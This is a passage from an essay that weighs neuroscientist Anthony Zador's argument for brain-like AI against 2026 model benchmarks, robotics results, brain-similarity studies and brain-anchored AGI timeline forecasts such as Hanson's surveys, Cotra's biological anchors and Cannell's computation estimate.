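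The learning rule is different too. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, sends the error backwards through the layers and uses the exact strength of every connection to work out how much each one contributed. Biologists know of no mechanism that would carry information about the strengths of later synapses back to earlier ones. Brains may still do something similar, since Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if the errors travel back through fixed random connections.

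Language models also train on far more words than a child hears, and on very little data about touch or movement. Their connection strengths normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas synapses change throughout life.

Brains and transformers both consist of simple units with adjustable connections, and Zador could count that as a shared design principle. But he gave a more specific example of what neuroscience can offer, the convolutional network, which copies part of the layout of the visual cortex. These networks were the standard design for recognising images in 2019. Each unit processes a small patch of the picture, and the same connection strengths repeat across the whole picture, so a network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another.

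In 2020 a Google team tried a transformer on images without most of this built-in structure. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. So the brain-inspired wiring helped networks learn from fewer pictures, but more data could make up for its absence.

### Better than a four-year-old?

In 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. For language this is no longer true. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, to design a prototype operating system. Starting with an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots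 on a laptop. This is the company's own account of one experiment, but understanding the request took more language than a four-year-old has.

The models still make things up. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* describes a test of factual recall and hallucination, scored from −100 to +100, on which the best model got 54.

Programming relies heavily on what people have already written. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test designed to exclude such help. The test consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned from the earlier ones.

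An AI's score for each level is (human baseline moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a cap, so an AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matched the baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So each game can be finished by some ordinary people with no practice, but an ordinary person wouldn't necessarily finish them all.

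| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first score was the best when the test came out. The others are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),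 after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the test.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score without the adapter. Astra therefore did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lacked memory of its own thinking.

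The right score for comparing models is 62.7%, but I think 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with a person, since people don't forget why they made their last move. The adapter's features are general tools for managing memory, whereas researchers at Duke built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

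With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI could finish the games. But Astra is much more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed.

Practice may explain some of the improvement. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than two other leading models. Models seem to have had similar practice for the earlier ARC tests. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the tests' own number code for colours, in which 3 means green, though nobody had mentioned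 the code. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement, but practice on similar games still might.

Even with that discount, Zador's comparison with a four-year-old no longer holds for reasoning as well as language. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what a four-year-old deals with.

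Common sense is harder to judge because so much of it concerns physical objects and the people around us. A model can explain why a full glass should stay upright, but testing whether it can apply this requires having it handle a real glass.

### Loading a dishwasher

Zador's other examples of what machines couldn't do were physical: building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher. Loading a dishwasher is the best test of the three, because few companies want a robot that can build nests.

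In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. The journalist Joanna Stern tested one for the *Wall Street Journal*. It loaded a dishwasher and took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge, but DroneXL (2025) reports that a person controlled it remotely for every task. The test showed that the robot's body can do chores when a person controls it. 1X plans to deliver the first Neos to American homes by the end of 2026, and OODA Loop expects that people may still handle some chores.

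The best independent assessment is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI. It considered only robots that act without human control and rated how close they were to doing particular jobs.

| Household job | Rating in February 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Slow, and less reliable with jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Often fails on the first try |
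| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in the lab | No robot has closed the bag |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No robot has made pasta or a salad from start to finish |

A robot from the company Figure has done one part of cleaning a kitchen. It loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, roughly 40% slower than a person. So Zador's statement, taken literally, is out of date. But the robot handled only larger items such as plates and glasses, and Figure hasn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot from another company, Sunday, handles cutlery but was still in early testing.

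Most of the success rates that Rivière and Denain cite come from the companies. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder clothes such as jeans. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock. The figures are much better when the objects are all alike. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate.

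A 95% success rate is less useful for handling dishes than for folding laundry. A robot that fails with one dish in 20 will average one and a half mistakes in a load of 30, and some of those dishes will break, while a badly folded T-shirt does no harm.

Robots look less capable in an academic contest than in the demonstrations. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, each team's software had to make a simulated robot do 50 long household chores. The winner scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

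Robots are much better at getting around than at handling objects. Some already deliver meals, carry goods through warehouses and inspect underwater cables. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. They also found that robots do best in surroundings arranged to suit them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but doesn't say who measured it. A factory can keep its parts in the same trays every day, while a home changes whenever someone buys new pans or leaves a pot half full of soup.

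By November 2026 general-purpose models had started to overtake specialised ones at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic says it also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's description of a video in which the model controls real robots that work on a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones. They still suggest that machines are quickly closing the gap with humans on physical tasks, even without a part based on the brain's areas for movement.

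### Learning on the job

People get better at a new job over months, without stopping to be retrained. A language model can't do this in the same way because its connections don't change while it is being used.

The obvious remedy is to let the connections keep changing, but this can damage what the network already knows. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid it by mixing old material with new when they retrain a model, but doing this for every user is slow and expensive.

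Developers choose to freeze a network's connections after training, though, and there are small-scale exceptions. In the 2024 contest on the first ARC test, the leading method was test-time training, which briefly trains the network on each new puzzle before it answers. It scored 53.5% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, compared with about 20% for the winner in 2020.

Most products rely on written notes instead. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra used its own shorthand to record what it had worked out. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With notes like these, and with the adapter preserving its reasoning, Astra learned unfamiliar rules in fewer moves than people did. So a model with fixed connections can learn a lot during a game.

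A job that lasts months is a harder test. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Later that year, newer models with better record-keeping ran the shop more profitably. Notes can fix this kind of mistake because "no staff discounts" is easy to write down. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, such as hearing that a colleague is tired or judging how tightly to hold an egg.

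Robots usually learn new skills through further training. Physical Intelligence says it collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in its set of challenges. That's quick for the field, but engineers still had to train the robots, and the average success rate was the 52% mentioned above. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on recipes it had already learned.

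The difference from a brain seems to matter most here. That may not last, since better notes and occasional retraining may be enough for many jobs.

### Do networks become brain-like by themselves?

A different version of Zador's claim could still be true if training makes networks resemble brains without their designers intending it. Neuroscientists have tried to measure this resemblance since the early 2010s.

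The usual method starts by showing the same pictures to an animal and to a network. The researchers record a neuron's response to each picture and the activity of the units in one layer of the network. Using most of the pictures, they find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicts the neuron's responses. They then test the prediction on the remaining pictures. Because a neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, even a perfect model would make errors, so they divide by an estimate of how well such a model could do:

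score = (correlation of prediction with response) ÷ (highest correlation possible).

If a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.8 and the network reaches 0.6, the network scores 75%.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial neural networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects. A network trained to name objects, without any brain data, explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses that any model could have explained. Networks that were better at naming objects generally predicted the neurons' responses better.

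Language seemed to give an even closer match. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening. On one set of brain scans, the best model scored close to 100%. But those scans were so noisy that the highest correlation possible was about 0.32, so a perfect score meant explaining about 0.32², or 10%, of the variation in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, as one would expect if the brain's language areas make predictions too.

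Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and found that some of that match came from how the data had been split. Sentences from the same passage had appeared in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two sentences read close together produce similar scans whatever they mean. A crude model that knew only which sentences were close together in time predicted the scans better than the language models did. When the researchers held back whole passages for the test, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for everything an untrained language model predicted. For a trained model, length and position accounted for part of the prediction, and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the rest.

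Modelling choices can also make a network resemble the brain. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves, and together they help it track its position. In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to track their own position developed units like grid cells. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete then trained thousands of such networks and found that most learned the task without developing a grid. Grids appeared mainly when the researchers represented the correct position in a particular way that they had little biological reason to choose.

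Another difficulty is that very different networks get similar scores. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the scans about equally well when other things were equal, and the pictures used in training made more difference than the architecture. We therefore can't use the score to determine which design is more like a brain. The results do suggest that whatever resemblance there is comes more from the training data than from the architecture, which fits Cannell's view better than Zador's.

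Studies from 2025 found that artificial networks can come to resemble the brain, but that the resemblance has limits. Josephine Raugel and colleagues at Meta found that a vision network came to resemble the brain's early visual areas first, and the prefrontal cortex only after much more training. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision networks and found that larger networks trained on more data made choices increasingly like people's, but their match with neurons stopped improving. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a similar plateau in language models. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas grew while they learned grammar, then levelled off as they continued to gain knowledge and reasoning ability.

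Behavioural tests can check the scores. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People identified the object by its shape about 96% of the time. A standard convolutional network, of a type that does well on brain comparisons, did so only 22% of the time and otherwise went by the surface. In 2023 a far larger transformer at Google reached 87%, though its designers had not tried to make it more like a visual cortex.

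So trained networks share some broad features with brains, especially in the early stages of vision. The later plateaus suggest that networks become more capable by methods unlike the brain's.

### Borrowing from human brains

Zador doubted that "merely scaling up current approaches" would achieve the intelligence of even simple animals. He had a point about scale, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on the original ARC puzzles, however much text they have learned from. The breakthrough came when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. But they found that idea by experimenting with language models and didn't need a map of the cortex.

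Zador was also wrong about the order. He recommended aiming for a mouse's intelligence before a person's, but developers built systems that handle language and mathematics without first matching a mouse. Moravec's paradox makes this less surprising, but Zador thought language would depend on abilities that evolved before it.

His central claim, that only a brain-like machine will match the whole set of human abilities, has not been refuted, since no machine has matched them all. The aeroplane is a fair comparison for a model that can write an operating system while the robots of the same year struggle with forks. But these gaps support his claim only if they persist. If Anthropic's robot results hold up outside its own tests, machines are gaining some of the missing abilities without becoming more like brains.

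Training data helps explain why Zador's argument failed first for language. A machine that had to develop human abilities from nothing might well need a structure like a brain's. But a language model learns from trillions of words that people have already produced, including arguments with their steps written out, so it can pick up abilities that come from the brain's peculiar wiring without having that wiring itself.

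Robots' trouble with dishes fits this explanation, since people handle dishes without recording how hard they grip. Rivière and Denain found that the companies working on the hardest robot tasks all start from models with broad pretraining, some on text and images or on video. Pretraining can teach these models what a tidy bedroom looks like, but they still need new data for the movements, such as the recordings from about 104 homes that Physical Intelligence used.

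Astra succeeded at games that nobody had written about, which suggests that it learned general methods for solving problems from human text, rather than only learning to repeat it. Even its private shorthand resembled algebra and computer code, which people invented. Later training with rewards may have added methods that no person wrote down. It's hard to tell which methods came from which source, because no one has trained a model to reason this broadly without giving it human text first.

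## How claims about the brain become dates for AGI

To put a date on AGI, a forecaster needs to know what machines can do in 2026, then estimate how much work is left and how fast researchers are getting through it. Several well-known forecasts base their estimate of the remaining work on a claim about the brain.

### Where "centuries" comes from

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, is the best-known source of the claim that AGI is centuries away. In 2012 he began asking people with at least 20 years in one area of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in the past 20 years. He asked about each area as people had understood it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes. Typical answers were 5–10%, he wrote in *AI Progress Estimate*, and at first nobody said progress was speeding up.

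The answers varied a lot by area. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that programs for problems such as drawing up a timetable without clashes had passed human level more than 20 years before.

Progress of 5% in 20 years is 0.25% a year, so the remaining 95% would take

95 ÷ 0.25 = 380 years.

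If a subfield of AI moves 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate. By this reasoning, Hanson wrote in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level.

This assumes a constant speed. Suppose instead that the speed starts at 0.25% a year and doubles every decade. The percentage covered after t years is then

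0.25 × (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1),

which reaches 95 after about 48 years. Counting from 2012, the same answer of 5% gives a date of 2392 at constant speed and 2060 with the doubling.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the constant-speed method to Hanson's 15 or so respondents and to 107 machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016. The median time remaining to human-level AI, counted from 2020, was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the 2016 group. Experience accounts for part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, answers from people with less than ten years in their area implied 24 more years, while answers from those with at least 20 years in their area implied 142, though there were only eight people in that group.

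Faster progress in recent years could explain that pattern, because a newcomer's average covers only those years. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their area was accelerating. But newcomers may also overrate the advances they have seen, and Hanson's group covered areas that the larger survey did not, such as analogy.

Carl Shulman objects that the constant-speed method has an absurd consequence. The computation available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years Hanson asked about. If the next 372 years brought similar growth, the largest training run would use about 10⁵³ times as much computation as in 2020, far more than all the animal brains in evolutionary history have performed. Shulman concludes that researchers' sense of progress must accelerate as they get more computation. Someone who thinks progress is limited mainly by ideas could reject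 this, since more computation wouldn't help researchers who didn't know what to do with it.

Since the survey, progress in at least some of the areas has been much faster than 5% in 20 years. Mitchell's field uses puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 did at least as well as college students on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and the models' scores fell much further than people's, so the skill was less general than it had looked. The progress is clearer in language, where machines would have reached human level around 2093 at Cardie's rate, but models already write and translate better than most people. Robotic grasping has improved more slowly, as Dollar's answer would suggest, although he said that progress was accelerating.

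In 2019, Hanson still predicted that AGI was at least a century away. He argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that intelligence comes from many tools, none of them fully general, so no single discovery is likely to produce AGI. Later, when GPT-3 was still a leading model, he gave a median estimate of 2150 for a machine that matches most people in every intellectual domain. He wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that our minds feel simple to us but contain far more complexity than introspection can reveal.

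If he is wrong about this and the mind relies mainly on one learning system, a single discovery could close much of the gap between AI and human intelligence. Past rates of progress in AI's subfields would then be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, which could be much earlier than 2150.

Hanson also proposed tracking how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers. He said that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. It is still low, but it is now rising quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, about 0.2% of world output. Their revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 700% over the previous six months.

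### Measuring the distance in computation

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would require. Epoch AI describes transformative AI as a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite AGI, since a machine could transform the economy and still lack some human abilities.

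*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The report gives six estimates, each based on a different idea of what training has to match in biology.

The simplest is a human lifetime. Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. That gives

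10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

She then multiplied this by about a thousand, because human-made devices usually cost far more to produce than their natural counterparts, and because babies may inherit assumptions about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. She also ruled out amounts that companies had already tried without success, which raised the median to about 10²⁸.

At the other extreme, training might have to repeat evolution's search. Cotra counted about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a tiny worm, with 10²¹ alive at a time and each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. The total is

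10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three of the other estimates concern a network somewhat more powerful than a brain, which performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers. The cost of training it depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might have to wait a year to find out whether its strategy worked. If training takes roughly one such trial for each adjustable number, the cost is

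10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × horizon = 3 × 10³⁰ × horizon in seconds.

A horizon of 30 seconds gives about 10³² FLOP, and one of a year gives about 10³⁸. Cotra's full formula gives somewhat lower figures for long horizons, because the number of trials grows more slowly than the size of the network. She considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The remaining estimate turns the genome's small capacity into a forecast. It keeps the computation of a brain-sized network but assumes only 7.5 × 10⁸ adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the genome. Natural selection gets its feedback over whole generations, so Cotra used an average horizon of about five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds:

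10¹⁶ × 7.5 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

She doubted that engineers would quickly find such a compact design, and used mice to explain why. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours. If genome length determined the cost of training, it would cost about $2 million to train a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as well as a person does. Nobody had built such a network, although several groups had tried to train networks that learn new skills quickly.

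To get a date, Cotra combined the six estimates with forecasts of the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods and the amount companies would spend. In her model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The mistake that mattered most

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of these forecasts with what happened, which used data from Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected training methods to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, an easy task where researchers had already found most of the savings, and had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

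Effective computation is the amount of computation that would have been needed to get the same result with older methods. Overall, it grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's figures implied 3.6-fold.

The table shows how much this matters. Its last two columns start from the 10²³ FLOP that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020 and assume constant growth at each rate. This is simpler than Cotra's model, in which growth slows.

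| What training has to match | FLOP needed | Cotra's weight | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% | 2036 | 2029 |
| A design as compact as the genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
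| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra left 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The weights come from her text, which gives the shortest horizon 20%. Epoch AI's summary gives the shortest horizon 15% and the longest 20%.

Estimates of the computation needed for AGI differ by a factor of 10¹³, depending on whether a child's learning is enough or engineers must repeat all of evolution. At the faster growth rate, that difference moves the date by only 12 years. For someone who accepts the evolution estimate, the choice of growth rate matters more, moving the date by 15 years.

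This is true only while growth continues. Companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely, and if it levels off, every extra factor of ten will take longer to reach. The dates in the later rows would then slip by much more than those in the earlier ones, and the dispute about the brain would matter again.

Known training runs already provide some evidence about the first row. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and Google's PaLM, from 2022, about 2.5 × 10²⁴, which is more than Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. Estimates for GPT-5, from 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁵. With methods three times as efficient each year, GPT-5 would have taken

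5 × 10²⁵ × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

to train in 2020. That is about what the lifetime estimate requires, and GPT-5 has not had the effect of an industrial revolution. Cotra attached a wide range to each estimate, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it supports her decision to give it little weight. No known run comes near the other five.

Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, he got 2030, a correction that involved no new knowledge about the brain.

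### Whether a machine needs a brain's computation

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is no guide to how much a machine needs, because the machine will use computation differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AGI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

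He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make extrapolation from the old ones pointless. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, he thought someone would probably discover better ones before then. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, though he gave few numbers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. He replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is meant to set limits on the date. In this view, the evolution estimate is a rough upper limit, since engineers who can plan ahead shouldn't need more computation than natural selection did.

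Even an upper limit on the computation AGI needs depends on further assumptions. Cotra counted the operations inside animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in, which a machine might need in order to learn the same things. Intelligence may also have evolved only through extraordinary luck, which our own existence can't rule out. The lower limit is even less secure, because a machine might learn more efficiently than a child, just as a calculator needs far less computation than a brain to multiply two numbers.

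Alexander thinks events have mostly favoured Cotra's approach, because AI has improved fairly smoothly as computation has grown and nothing has replaced deep learning. The main surprise was how much models improved when developers let them reason at length before answering. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders count this as the kind of new method he predicted, but Alexander considers it too small a change to qualify. He gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI before the 2050s, although it seems to be coming early for a different reason.

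If Yudkowsky is right that biological and artificial computation are unrelated, the FLOP figures in the table lose their justification. That alone is no reason to expect AGI sooner, because a machine could as easily need more computation than any of the estimates as less. His earlier date depends on his separately expecting researchers to find better methods.

### Cannell's single number

Cannell, who thinks the cortex is a universal learner, made a forecast in 2022 that takes the human lifetime much more seriously than Cotra did. He proposed that the ability of any well-designed brain or network is roughly proportional to the total computation it has used in learning:

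P = C × T,

where C is the computation in each step and T is the number of steps. For a person, he estimated the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations a second over a billion seconds, or 10²⁵ in total. He compared this with the totals for several animals and networks.

| Learner | Total computation in learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
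| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

He argued that this order closely matches how intelligent these animals and networks seem. He extrapolated the growth of training runs to predict that AI would become about as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. He accepted that AGI might require new algorithms, but thought more computation would lead to them, because good ideas were plentiful and the computation to test them was scarce.

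The order of the animals is fairly uncontroversial, but where they rank relative to the networks is mostly Cannell's own judgement. For instance, he placed a network that played the video game Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven in intelligence. The network had learned by copying human players, which he acknowledged was a kind of cheating.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training runs passed his human total in 2023. Cannell allowed for a roughly tenfold error and expected AGI only once many research groups could afford such runs, so his forecast could still come true. But a single number can't describe abilities as uneven as those of today's systems, which can prove new theorems while robots still struggle with cutlery. He did expect robots to lag, partly because the chips that fit inside them are too weak. Weak chips may matter less now that a large model running elsewhere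 can control a robot.

Cannell's forecast assumes that the human brain is a bigger primate brain that trains for longer, with no important new mechanism. The neuron counts support this, but they don't imply an early date. Hanson similarly thinks that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, and he takes this as a reason not to expect a sudden breakthrough in AI. Cannell's date for AGI is 2032 and Hanson's is 2150, because Cannell thinks intelligence needs only a few ingredients, which are already familiar, while Hanson thinks it needs a great many.

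Zador thinks a child's learning works only because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years preparing the brain for it. If he is right, Cannell's estimate of 10²⁵ leaves out most of the computation needed. If engineers had to repeat all of evolution's search, the requirement would rise to Cotra's 10⁴¹. At the growth rates in the earlier table, the extra factor of 10¹⁶ would take another 16 to 29 years. Training on human text may supply part of what evolution supplied, which would shorten the delay.

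### Forecasts that start from machines

Many current forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can do instead of starting with the brain. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

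Wiblin says this horizon has been doubling about every four months since 2024, and the best models can often do tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would begin to seriously improve itself once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months.

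If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, reaching a working month of 170 hours takes

log₂(170 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

or about 14 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 months. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would therefore pass a month in the summer of 2027 and a year in the summer of 2028.

Neither date is a forecast of AGI. Wiblin points out that programming is unusually easy to train for, because the tasks are clearly specified and it is easy to check whether a program works. The people in METR's comparison were also new to the software they worked on, and an employee who knew it well might be up to ten times as fast. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third and fails the rest however many times it tries, so a company couldn't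 simply dismiss its programmers.

This method needs no estimate of the brain's computation, but extending it from software to AGI still requires an assumption about intelligence. If most mental skills come from one general ability, a model that can manage a year-long software project should soon manage other long projects. But if they come from many separate mechanisms, the model might write software for a year without help and still be unable to run a café. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive.

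The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when they expect AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date.

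Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists. Combining the two medians gives only a rough figure, but the chance of AGI by 2050 is then about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

so the year by which the experts think AGI more likely than not is somewhat later than 2050. The survey doesn't commit them to any shared theory of the brain. But an expert who thinks human abilities are highly specialised has more reason to expect a few occupations to hold out for decades, and one who thinks a single learner produces them all has more reason to expect the last occupations to follow soon after the others.

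LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks do start from a claim about animals. Much like Moravec before him, Brooks argued in 1990 that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move around. LeCun says something similar about dogs.

For a 2018 book by Martin Ford, Brooks gave 2200 as the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer. He expects a new kind of AI that learns how the physical world works to reach animal intelligence fairly soon. Brooks, after decades of building robots, expects this to take far longer.

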